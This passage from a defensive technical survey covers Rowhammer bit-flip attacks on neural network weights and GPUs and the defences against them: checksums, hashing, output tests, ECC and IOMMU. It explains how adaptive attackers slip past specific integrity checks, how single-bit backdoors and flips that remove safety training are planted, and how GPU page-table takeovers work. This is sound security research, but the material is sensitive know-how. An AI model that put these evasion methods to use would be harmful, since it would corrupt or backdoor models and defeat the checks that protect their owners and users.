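All these designs save effort by predicting what the attacker will do, so an adaptive attacker will try something else. Against RADAR, the attacker can flip the bit next to the sign bit instead, which changes a weight by 64. S_B then changes only if M crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. Li and colleagues found that about 30 of these flips did as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten sign-bit flips. RADAR would almost certainly detect some of them but leave about half in place. Adding a third bit to the signature, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, fixes this but takes 50% more storage.

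HASHTAG's weak point is the layers it doesn't hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but they tested only the 2019 bit search, which isn't designed to avoid those layers. An attacker who avoided them would still have 19 of ResNet-18's 21 layers to work with. They report a 100% detection rate, but they didn't test whether changing only those 19 layers could ruin the model unnoticed.

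Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroPots has been tested only against attacks that use gradients. Galil and colleagues' attack instead picks the largest weights in the early layers. It might miss the decoys, because NeuroPots divides their outgoing weights by γ, which makes them smaller.

### Protecting the checker and checking in time

A check is useful only if the attacker can't change the reference value to match the damaged weights. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their reference values in on-chip memory, and NeuroPots keeps its clean weights in a trusted execution environment. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also argue that HASHTAG's data would be safe in ordinary memory, because anything smaller than 5 KB would be hard to hit with Rowhammer. CoarseHammer weakens that argument by showing that small targets are much easier to hit when the attacker doesn't need to flip a particular bit.

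A random flip in a reference value usually causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack. RADAR would respond by setting a group of undamaged weights to zero, and HASHTAG would reload an undamaged model. An attacker who could trigger false alarms repeatedly could keep the service from running. The checking program also needs protection, since a flip in its code might disable it.

The timing of checks matters as much as safe storage. Checking a model only when it loads misses later changes, and periodic checks leave gaps. Liu and colleagues cite a DeepHammer attack that took 66 seconds, so a model checked every ten minutes could give wrong answers for most of the interval between checks. Yamamoto and Matsuura check stored results before each batch of requests, which limits the damage from a corrupted block to one batch.

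RADAR checks weights as they move from main memory into the processor's cache, before the model computes with them. HASHTAG computes its hashes while the model runs, so the system has to hold back each answer until the check finishes. If the model and the checker read the weights from memory separately, a bit could flip between the two reads, and the check might pass even though the model used different weights.

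### Biases and normalisation values

RADAR computes its signatures from 8-bit weights, and NeuroPots guards only the outgoing weights of its decoy neurons. HASHTAG includes biases when it ranks the layers, but describes hashing only the weights. Abumandour and colleagues point out that such defences don't protect the high-precision parameters that CoarseHammer attacks.

These parameters are easy to include because there are so few of them. The ResNet-18 that Abumandour and colleagues tested has one bias per output channel, about 4,800 in all. At 32 bits each, they take up 19 KB, compared with 11.2 MB for the weights. Llama-3.2-3B has about 175,000 normalisation values, which take up 700 KB in a model of roughly 3.2 GB. Checking these parameters would increase the data to read by about 0.2% for ResNet-18 and 0.02% for Llama-3.2-3B. Even in DS-CNN, the small speech model with the largest share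 of high-precision parameters, the increase would be about 11%.

However, RADAR's signature would need changing. Flipping bit 16 of a bias changes M by 65,536, which is an even multiple of both 256 and 128, so neither S_A nor S_B changes. The same is true of every bit from 9 upwards, including the most damaging ones. Zeroing would also be a poor repair, because a normalisation value of zero removes part of the signal.

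HASHTAG's hash works on bytes, so it could process 32-bit biases without modification and would always catch a single bit flip. The defender could also keep a full spare copy of these parameters, since they are small, and restore them exactly. Leaving them out is therefore a flaw in particular designs, since detection can cover these parameters with little overhead.

### Checking everything

A defender who checks all the parameters doesn't have to predict which ones an attacker will choose. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 reduces any amount of data to 256 bits, and its design makes it infeasible to find altered data with the same hash. The check needs no secret key or secret order, so the attacker may read the reference value and know the whole method, as long as they can't change the reference value or the checker.

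The main drawback of hashing is the time it takes. At 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one modern processor core, hashing 7 billion 8-bit weights takes 3.5 seconds. That is far too slow to repeat for every word a language model generates, but hashing every five minutes would occupy the core only about 1% of the time. Hashing the model in 1 MB pieces would produce about 7,000 hashes, or 224 KB, and show which piece to reload from disk.

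A selective check can also be combined with a full hash. The selective check runs with every inference and quickly catches an ordinary bit-search attack. The full hash catches anything the selective check missed within a few minutes, but the model may give wrong answers until then.

Special hardware can close that gap by checking every weight as the chip reads it. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a circuit for language models with 4-bit weights. The circuit hides a short keyed check in the lowest bits of every 512 weights, much as *SANAI* hides error-correcting bits, and adds a 128-bit tag to every 8 KB. The chip can start computing once the first short checks pass, but it doesn't release results until the full tag matches.

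The tags add 0.2% to the size of the weights. In a simulation of the hardware reading all the weights of a small Qwen model, checking added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design that stores all its checks separately. Changing the lowest bits made the models slightly worse at predicting text, raising perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. The circuit is a larger drawback. Together with its memory, it takes up an area equal to 25% of the accelerator, and a customer can't add it to an existing chip.

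## Testing the model's outputs and rebuilding the original weights

A defender can test for damage without checking the stored weights by running the model on an input whose correct output is known and seeing whether the output has changed. One test can reveal damage to weights, biases, normalisation values or program code, because all of them affect the output. However, it reveals only damage that changes the output for that input.

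### A fixed test for language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for language models. While the model is undamaged, the defender runs a fixed text through it and records the numbers the last layer produces just before the model chooses its next token (a word or part of one). The system later reruns the text and treats any difference from the recorded numbers as damage.

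This is much stricter than comparing answers. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested temporary faults in a medical language model. Flipping one of the top eight bits of a running total changed the model's multiple-choice answer in only 5.8% of trials but altered the text it wrote in 84.9%.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. Longer test texts detected more flips but took more time:

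| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 94% matches the average for 200-token tests, but five of the ten models scored between 91% and 94%. The running times assume a test after every prompt and answers of up to 200 tokens. With shorter answers, the test would take a larger share of the time.

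Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The test also detected every trial of two attacks that remove a model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips, but neither attack was designed to evade the test. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that a single fixed text may leave some weights unused, which an adaptive attacker could exploit.

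Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest running the test alongside users' requests, but requiring an exact match could then also cause false alarms. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical outputs when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed fixed, but processing other requests in the same batch usually changed the result. Software can remove this effect, but *LM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when one request in a batch needed it. Running the test on its own avoids the problem.

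### Locating and rebuilding the damaged weights

When the test fails, LM-Fix first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the wrong value exists only in the cache. If the fault remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. It then searches that layer's grid of weights by column and by row.

Suppose a layer has nine weights in three rows and three columns. To test a column, the system multiplies its weights by 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom and adds the products. It then turns the grid on its side and does the same for each row. Here, an attacker has flipped the sign bits of two weights:

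| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 → **−123** | −3 | 2 | 5 → **−123** |
| Row 2 | 7 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 6 | −1 → **127** | 3 | 13 → **269** |
| Column total | 37 → **−91** | −14 → **370** | 13 | |

The totals are wrong for columns 1 and 2 and for rows 1 and 3. These cross at four positions, so LM-Fix treats all four weights as suspect, although two are undamaged. To solve for two unknowns in each column, it needs a second stored total. With the inputs 1, 1 and 1, the clean total for column 1 was 18. Calling the suspect weights a and c, and using the intact 7, the two totals give:

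a + 14 + 3c = 37

a + 7 + c = 18

These simplify to a + 3c = 23 and a + c = 11, so c = 6 and a = 5. Solving column 2 the same way, with its clean totals of −14 and −8, gives −3 and −1. This restores the damaged weights to their original values and leaves the healthy ones unchanged.

With floating-point weights, rounding errors could make these solutions slightly wrong. LM-Fix avoids this by reading each weight's bits as a whole number. For example, the 16-bit pattern for 0.75 becomes 14,848. Whole-number sums are exact, so the solution recovers every original bit.

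LM-Fix can repair up to 50 weights per layer. Solving for 50 unknowns in a column requires 50 stored totals, and a column in a large model may hold about 3,000 weights, so the totals add about 1.7% to the number of stored values. This is close to the 1.9% to 5% extra memory that Tahmasivand and colleagues report. MILR needs far more storage because it tries to rebuild whole layers. LM-Fix's 50-weight limit could be a problem with XTS encryption, where one flip scrambles sixteen 8-bit weights, so four flips in one layer could damage more than 50.

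Tahmasivand and colleagues report that repair with LM-Fix was over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model from a local disk or a remote server. A fairer comparison would be with reloading only the damaged layer, which a stored hash of each layer could identify. LM-Fix's advantage is clearest on small devices that have a slow network connection and no local copy of the model.

### Finding the damage by comparing or weakening blocks

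BitFlipScope looks for the damaged part of a language model in two ways, depending on whether the defender has a clean copy to run beside it. Language models consist of a series of blocks. Each block computes an adjustment and adds it to the signal passing through:

h′ = h + F(h)

If the defender has a clean copy of the model, they run the same text through both models and compare each block's outputs. The first block where the outputs differ by more than normal numerical noise is the damaged one. BitFlipScope then narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes the groups of weights there, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. Copying back the clean weights restored full accuracy in every test.

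Karamat and colleagues estimate that the method reduces the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million in a 16-block model. The estimate understates the work involved, because the defender also has to load and run a second model. A defender who had recorded hashes of the weights in advance could find the altered weights by checking the running model against those hashes, without a second model.

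Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope multiplies one block's adjustment by a factor α and measures how the model's error changes on a set of questions with known answers:

h′ = h + αF(h)

In a healthy block, changing α between 0.6 and 1.4 makes little difference. In a damaged block, raising α makes the errors much worse and lowering it reduces them. The defender can then set α to zero for the damaged block, which removes the block's adjustment but lets the signal through.

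The method correctly identified the damaged block in all eight main tests, four on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and four on one with 8 billion. Removing the block raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the attack. The larger model's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the attack. These flips were chosen to do severe damage, so the results are little evidence that the method would find a flip that hardly affects ordinary questions.

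### Rerunning the model and limiting its signals

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) checks an image classifier on every input by running a smaller "checker" model beside it. If the two models give the same label, the system accepts it. If they disagree, the main model runs again and the system accepts the second result, whatever it is.

The checker is less accurate than the main model, so the two sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong. A larger checker disagrees less often but costs more to run. If its layers are α times as wide as the main model's, it takes about α² times as much computation. Li, Li and colleagues approximate the rate of agreement as b − a/α, where a and b are constants measured for each task. The total extra computation is then:

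α² + 1 − b + a/α

This is smallest when α is the cube root of a/2. For CIFAR-10, a is 0.003, so the best checker is about 11% as wide as the main model. Running it adds less than 1% to the computation, and unnecessary second runs add about 8%. The claim that DeepDyve removes 90% of the risk for about 10% more computation doesn't hold for every task, since the overhead rose to about 36% with 200 types of image instead of ten.

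*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a method that avoids running the network a second time. Ranger records the largest signal that each activation layer produces on part of the training data, then reduces any later signal above that limit to the limit. If a layer's limit is 10 and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10. The network can often tolerate this smaller error.

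In a model that steers a car, one fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°. Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong answer from 14.92% to 0.44% and added an average of 0.53% more computation. Chen and colleagues assumed that faults occur only in the processor's calculations and that error correction protects the memory.

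Abumandour and colleagues tested both defences against CoarseHammer, which breaks those assumptions by changing stored parameters. Ranger didn't lower the attack's success rate on any of the six classifiers. Signals in an 8-bit model can't exceed the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits were exactly the ends of that range. A damaged bias holds its channel at one end for every input, which is still within Ranger's limits. Stricter limits for each channel helped only ResNet-50, where the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%.

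DeepDyve detected the attack. After 20 bit flips in the main model and 20 in the checker, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, compared with 9% of inputs, all false alarms, before the attack. But it couldn't restore the right answers because the second run used the same damaged parameters.

Li, Li and colleagues argued that an attacker would need several minutes to repeat a Rowhammer attack, far longer than the gap between two runs. Repeating a calculation corrects a passing fault, but if the first attack changed a weight, that weight stays wrong until something rewrites it.

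*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes generating a language model's first token twice and comparing the results, which caught 82.2% of injected faults and delayed the token by 3.37%. But if a weight had changed, both attempts would use it and probably produce the same wrong token. DeepDyve detects such changes because its checker has separate weights. A sudden jump in disagreements between the model and the checker would be a useful alarm if the system responded by restoring the model instead of rerunning it.

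### Why a test can miss a flip

A damaged weight affects the output only through the signal it multiplies. If a bit flip changes a weight from 7 to −121 but the test input produces a signal of 0 there, the product is 0 before and after the flip. Another input might produce a signal of 10, in which case the flip changes the product from 70 to −1,210.

Backdoor attacks exploit this property, since the damage shows only when the input contains the trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted such backdoors in floating-point image classifiers by flipping a single bit. The models gave images with the trigger the attacker's label 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit attack on quantised models.

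An accuracy test would almost certainly miss these backdoors. LM-Fix might detect some of them, because its test fails if the last layer's numbers change even slightly, but Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test it against backdoors. Accuracy tests can also miss the attack in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, whose bit flips make the model's answers too long but largely preserve its usefulness.

If a bit flip changes the model's output for a fraction q of inputs, the chance that k random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᵏ. For a flip that affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and about 460 are needed to detect it with 99% probability. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the tests, q is practically zero and more tests don't help. Hashing the weights detects the flip regardless of which inputs it affects.

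### How many wrong answers get out

The interval between checks limits how many corrupted answers a service can release. If a service gives R answers a second and checks the model every T seconds, a bit flip just after one check can affect up to R × T answers before the next. At 20 answers a second, checking every five minutes allows up to 6,000 corrupted answers, or 3,000 on average if the flip happens at a random time. Checking every ten seconds reduces the maximum to 200. Answers given while the check is running add slightly to these totals.

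The limit applies only to flips that the check can detect. Repeating the same test on the same damaged weights gives the same result, so a test that misses a flip once will miss it again. Changing the test text each time gives the defender another chance to catch the flip.

LM-Fix can test the model after it generates each answer and before the user sees it. If the test fails, the system repairs the model and generates the answer again, so the user doesn't receive an answer with detectable corruption. This works for changed weights, but a temporary fault may disappear before the test begins. Holding each answer until the test finishes also prevents a chat service from showing words as the model generates them.

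Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks are safe too because Rowhammer is slow, citing the roughly 30 hours per memory bank that the GPUHammer researchers needed to produce a useful flip. But an attacker can search for flippable cells in their own memory before the attack, as Abumandour and colleagues did. Even if the attack takes hours, the model can give wrong answers from the moment the flip succeeds until the next check. The owner should therefore choose the interval based on how many wrong answers would be acceptable.

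### Choosing how to recover

After detecting damage, the owner can reload a clean copy, solve for the lost values, neutralise the damaged part or stop the model. Each option relies on different data, and only the last immediately prevents the attacker from corrupting more answers.

| Response | What must be trustworthy | Time unavailable | What prevents a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload a clean copy | The saved model and the program that loads it | Seconds to minutes | Nothing, unless the weights move to safer memory |
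| Solve for the lost values | The stored totals, the undamaged weights and the repair program | Over 100 times less than a full reload in LM-Fix's tests | Nothing, because the weights stay in the same cells |
| Neutralise the damaged part | The method that locates the damage | Very little once located | Nothing, and each new attack may remove more of the model |
| Stop the model | The alarm | Until someone restores the service | The model is off, but the attacker has caused an outage |

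How long reloading takes depends on how much of the system has to restart. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports start-up times of about 50 seconds for language models with under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with over 400 billion. With fast storage, loading the weights accounts for only 7% to 10% of start-up time in *Breaking the Ice* (2026). Overwriting the weights while the program keeps running could therefore be much faster than restarting it.

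However, a fast reload may bring the damage back. Operating systems keep recently read files in main memory so that programs can reopen them quickly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model started in about 11 seconds from such a cached copy, compared with 138.5 to 201.2 seconds from storage. But DeepHammer and several later attacks flipped bits in cached copies of model weights, so a program that reloads from the same copy would load the same flips. The defender should check the reloaded weights against a hash, or discard the cached copy and read the file from storage.

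Solving for the weights carries a similar risk. If a stored total has changed, the equations give the wrong weights, and the repair writes them into the model. Running the test again after the repair would usually reveal the mistake. Neutralising works without a clean copy of the weights, but it reduces the model's accuracy, whether it removes a whole block, as in BitFlipScope, or zeroes a group of weights, as in RADAR.

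If the owner restores the weights to the same memory cells, the attacker can flip them again. Restarting the program doesn't reliably prevent this, because operating systems often reuse recently freed memory. *Copy-on-Flip* addresses this problem on servers with error-correcting memory. When corrected errors suggest an attack, the operating system moves the data to another page of memory and stops using the vulnerable one. A model's owner could do the same after a failed check, or move the model to a machine that the attacker doesn't share.

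Without such a move, the attacker can keep interrupting the service. *CSI:Rowhammer* (Juffinger, 2023) accepts such interruptions as the worst remaining outcome for a system that authenticates all of its memory. For a medical or driving system, a brief stop may be safer than continuing with damaged weights if a backup can take over.

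## Error-correcting memory and its limits under deliberate attack

Many servers and workstation GPUs already have error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which works without information about the model. It stores a few check bits with each small piece of data, and the memory controller uses them to repair a flipped bit before a program receives the data. ECC works very well against accidental errors. NVIDIA also recommends it against Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, and it stopped the published ones until August 2026.

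### One, two and three flips in a word

The usual code, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. A miniature version protects four data bits with four check bits. Suppose the data is a weight of 5, stored as the 4-bit integer 0101, whose bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the word, and the check bits go in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The controller sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

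- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- the whole word: positions 1 to 8

Each bit's position is the sum of the numbers of the groups it belongs to, so the bit at position 3 is in groups 1 and 2. If one bit flips, the number of 1s in each of its groups becomes odd, and adding those groups' numbers gives the bit's position. The number of 1s in the whole word shows whether an odd or even number of bits flipped.

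| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Odd groups | Whole word | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none | even | 5 |
| One | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | odd | 5, after repair of position 3 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 4 | even | an error signal |
| Three | **1** | 1 | **1** | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | odd | −8, after a false repair of position 7 |

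With two flips, the odd groups point to position 6, where nothing is wrong. But the whole word is still even, which rules out a single flip, so the controller reports an error it can't correct. Three flips make the word odd, as one flip would, so the controller flips a correct bit in position 7, passes on −8 instead of 5, and records a successful correction. In longer codes, three flips sometimes point to a position that doesn't exist, which reveals the error, but they often cause the same kind of false repair.

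### Why accidents rarely defeat it

NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. *GPUThor* infers from tests on an A6000 that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes of data, which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. A full SECDED code for 16 bytes needs nine check bits, so the real code must either differ in some detail from what the paper infers or fail to detect some pairs of bit flips.

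If n bit flips fall at random over N memory words, about n²/(2N) words will contain two flips. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights fills 437.5 million 16-byte words. Even if 1,000 random bits flipped before any were rewritten, the chance that any two shared a word would be about 0.1%, and the chance that any three did would be less than one in a billion.

Rowhammer is more likely than cosmic rays to flip several bits in the same memory word, for two reasons. First, an attacker can produce flips in bulk, and ten times as many flips give a hundred times as many words with two flipped bits. Second, vulnerable cells stay in the same place, so an attacker who finds a word with two or three of them can target it and cause the same error repeatedly, whereas cosmic rays strike at random.

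### What it costs on a GPU

Server memory usually stores check bits on extra chips. Graphics cards with GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs, store them in ordinary memory instead, so ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's capacity, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and the card has to move more data. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured up to 12% less memory bandwidth and a 3% to 10% slowdown in machine-learning tasks.

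Some owners leave ECC off to avoid this overhead. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. *GPUThor* used four cards, three of them from a provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

### From damaged weights to control of the machine

After *GPUHammer* appeared in July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was sound advice against an attack that produced only isolated bit flips. Many cards still ran without ECC, however, and in 2026 three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, showed that an attacker could do much more to those cards than damage a model.

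All three target page tables, the records that translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. A GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory as users' data. A flip in the right entry can redirect one of the attacker's own addresses to a page table, which the attacker can then edit to reach any location on the card. Lin, Yan and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of which were suitable for this attack. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours, and the takeover then took less than 20 seconds.

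The researchers used this access to change one instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that models use for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking a hash of the weights would not have detected the attack, because it didn't change them. The access also let the researchers copy a language model's weights from a running server.

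The attacks can then spread from the card to the host computer. A GPU can write to the computer's main memory, and a circuit called the IOMMU limits which parts it can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). GPUBreach works with it on, because NVIDIA's driver trusts some of the data the GPU is allowed to write. Corrupting that data gave the attacker administrator control.

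Accounts of GDDRHammer differ slightly. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer doesn't open an administrator shell, whereas Schneier quotes one of its inventors as saying it gives access to all of the CPU's memory. The difference hardly matters to a model's owner, since the attack would expose the model either way.

*GPUThor* compares the number of bit flips each attack produced on an A6000 whose ECC was off. The last column is calculated from those counts using the formula for random flips.

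| Attack | Flips per GB | Expected words with two flips, per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GeForge | 18 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 98 |

The first three attacks had practically no chance of producing an error that ECC couldn't correct. GDDRHammer had a higher chance, with an expected 0.2 words containing such an error across the whole 48 GB card. This fits the GDDRHammer researchers' warning, reported by Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that ECC only slows such attacks.

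### More flips than ECC can repair

GPUThor, published in August 2026, hammers memory much more intensively. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). Four banks were tested on each card, and across all the cards 387 words contained two flips and two words contained three. The A5000 had 306 of the words with two flips and both of the words with three.

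The flips were barely more clustered than by chance. For that many flips scattered at random over those banks, the formula gives about 335 doubles. GPUThor produced so many flips that some were bound to land in the same word, so it didn't need to aim several at one word.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, the one card in their own laboratory. Hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, roughly one an hour. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. In one further error, three bits flipped and the controller flipped a fourth, as in the miniature code. It counted the error as corrected, so the corruption went unreported.

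Detection didn't always come in time either. After an uncorrectable error, the A6000 took about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs running on it, and until then they could use the corrupted data. With the IOMMU off, taking over the host computer needed less than one millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable place for this. The silent error was too, and because it didn't stop the GPU, it allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack that followed took under two minutes.

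The A6000 is the only card on which *GPUThor* demonstrates a takeover with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes one for all four vulnerable cards. The same attack produced no flips on the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory, or on several newer cards, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. It also failed on the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, which belong to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards. *GPUThor* argues that triple flips would also defeat the error correction on server cards such as the A100, but nobody in this line of work has yet flipped a bit on one.

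ECC still gave the weights strong protection on the A6000. It turned nearly every multi-bit error into a crash, detecting 94 for each one it missed. To change a chosen weight silently, an attacker would need to find three vulnerable cells in the same 16 bytes and get that weight stored there. CoarseHammer can use any bits in a model's high-precision parameters, but it typically needs several flips, and with ECC on, each flip would require its own triple error. An attacker could more easily crash the GPU or corrupt a page table.

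### When detection stops the GPU

On the A6000, an uncorrectable error ends every program on the card, including those of other users, and the card then needs a reset. *GPUThor* cites an average repair time of 0.3 hours for cloud machines with GPUs. At one error an hour, the machine would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or hit its weights.

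The card can also run out of spare memory for repairs. After each uncorrectable error, it replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spares at the next reset. The ninth error marks the card as defective, which happened within 18 hours on the A6000. From then on, the vulnerable row stays in use and the attacker can trigger the same error repeatedly. A dishonest owner could also use this to claim a free replacement under warranty.

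Software checks that halt a model have the same weakness. Designers can reduce it by limiting how much has to stop. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an error to the program that encountered it, so other customers' programs can keep running. Confinement doesn't help a model whose own weights contain the error, and its owner still needs a second machine or a fast way to reload the model.

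Operators can also act before the first crash. ECC normally corrects many single-bit flips for each double-bit flip that occurs, so a sudden rise in the count of corrected errors can serve as a warning. However, the A6000's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and GPUThor can produce far more.

### When the attacker controls the machine

Most of the defences in earlier sections assume an attacker who can flip bits but can't freely read or write memory. A successful page-table attack breaks that assumption. The attacker can then read a padded or shuffled layout directly, however often the defender renews it, and can copy private weights stored unencrypted in GPU memory. An attacker who also controls the host can replace the reference values that a software check uses, or change the check so that it always reports success.

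A test that runs on another computer would be harder to disable. That computer could send the model known inputs and check its answers. This would have revealed the cuBLAS attack, because the attack reduced accuracy to almost nothing. But an attacker who recognised the test could restore the original instruction until the test ended.

The page tables therefore need protection at least as much as the weights do. Lin, Yan and colleagues suggest that the driver keep the tables in a separate part of memory, away from rows that users can hammer. The driver should also check the size and range of every value that comes from the GPU, which would close the route they used to bypass the IOMMU. Authentication tags would catch altered page-table entries no matter how many bits had flipped.

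Separating customers also helps. The confidential mode gives each customer a whole GPU. When customers share a GPU, some NVIDIA server models can divide the memory so that no two customers use the same bank. Lin and colleagues expect this division to block *GPUHammer*'s attack on another customer's model, but they didn't test it.

### NVIDIA's advice and better memory

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, owners should still enable ECC but not treat it as a complete defence. They should also turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone can't fully solve the problem.

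The GPUThor results support using ECC and the IOMMU together. With ECC on and the IOMMU off, 27 of the 95 uncorrected errors on the A6000 could be used to take over the host. With both on, only the one silent error let the researchers do so. The IOMMU is much weaker without ECC, since GPUBreach bypassed it with ordinary single-bit flips. Neither ECC nor the IOMMU prevents the crashes.

A lasting solution has to stop the flips inside the memory. The refresh protection in current chips can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers overwhelm it by accessing many others as decoys. Two newer methods are stronger:

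- Refresh management gives the memory extra time to refresh vulnerable rows after heavy activity. Sims reports that the standards for DDR5 main memory and GDDR6 include it, but that processors with DDR5 memory had yet to use it. Some GDDR6X graphics memory may already do so, which *GPUThor* offers as a possible reason why its attack failed there.
- Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip asks the controller to pause while it refreshes the neighbouring rows. Decoys don't help the attacker, because no row goes uncounted. The method was developed for DDR5, and The Next Web expects it to reach GPUs only in future products.

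Counting activations still slows memory down. The limit has to be lower than the number of activations that causes a flip, and as that number falls in newer memory, the pauses become more frequent. An attacker might also trigger pauses on purpose to slow other users down. *GPUThor* notes that nobody has yet measured how much such methods would slow GPUs down or how much storage they would need.

Stronger codes would raise the number of flips an attacker needs. Chipkill, a code for server memory, can correct several wrong bits if they all come from one chip, but it needs more storage and bandwidth than SECDED. Newer GPU memory, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, has error correction built into the memory chips. It can hide single flips, but several flips in one word can still defeat it, as attacks on DDR5 have shown.

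## Accidental faults, and faults outside the weights

Error-correcting memory repairs bits that flip in storage, but a chip can still read the right numbers and calculate the wrong result. Hiding a model's parameters does nothing to prevent this, because nobody is choosing which bits go wrong. Checking the stored weights doesn't help much either, since they may be correct. Weight checks can also miss an attack that flips bits in the program that runs the model, or in the temporary data the model produces while running.

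### How often training runs go wrong

Training a large language model occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, so a fault that is very rare on any one GPU happens regularly across the whole cluster. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models, and Meta's attribution of six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3.

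Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance and detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's earlier estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the monitor checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and other tests found a faulty GPU that it had missed.

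Every incident recurred on the same GPU, which points to lasting defects rather than cosmic rays. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year into service, probably from wear. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs because many failed only on particular operations or input values. Error-correction counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

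Zheng and colleagues instead rerun the suspect training steps on two groups of machines and compare the results bit by bit. They have found 40 defective GPUs this way, and have occasionally traced errors to ordinary processors too.

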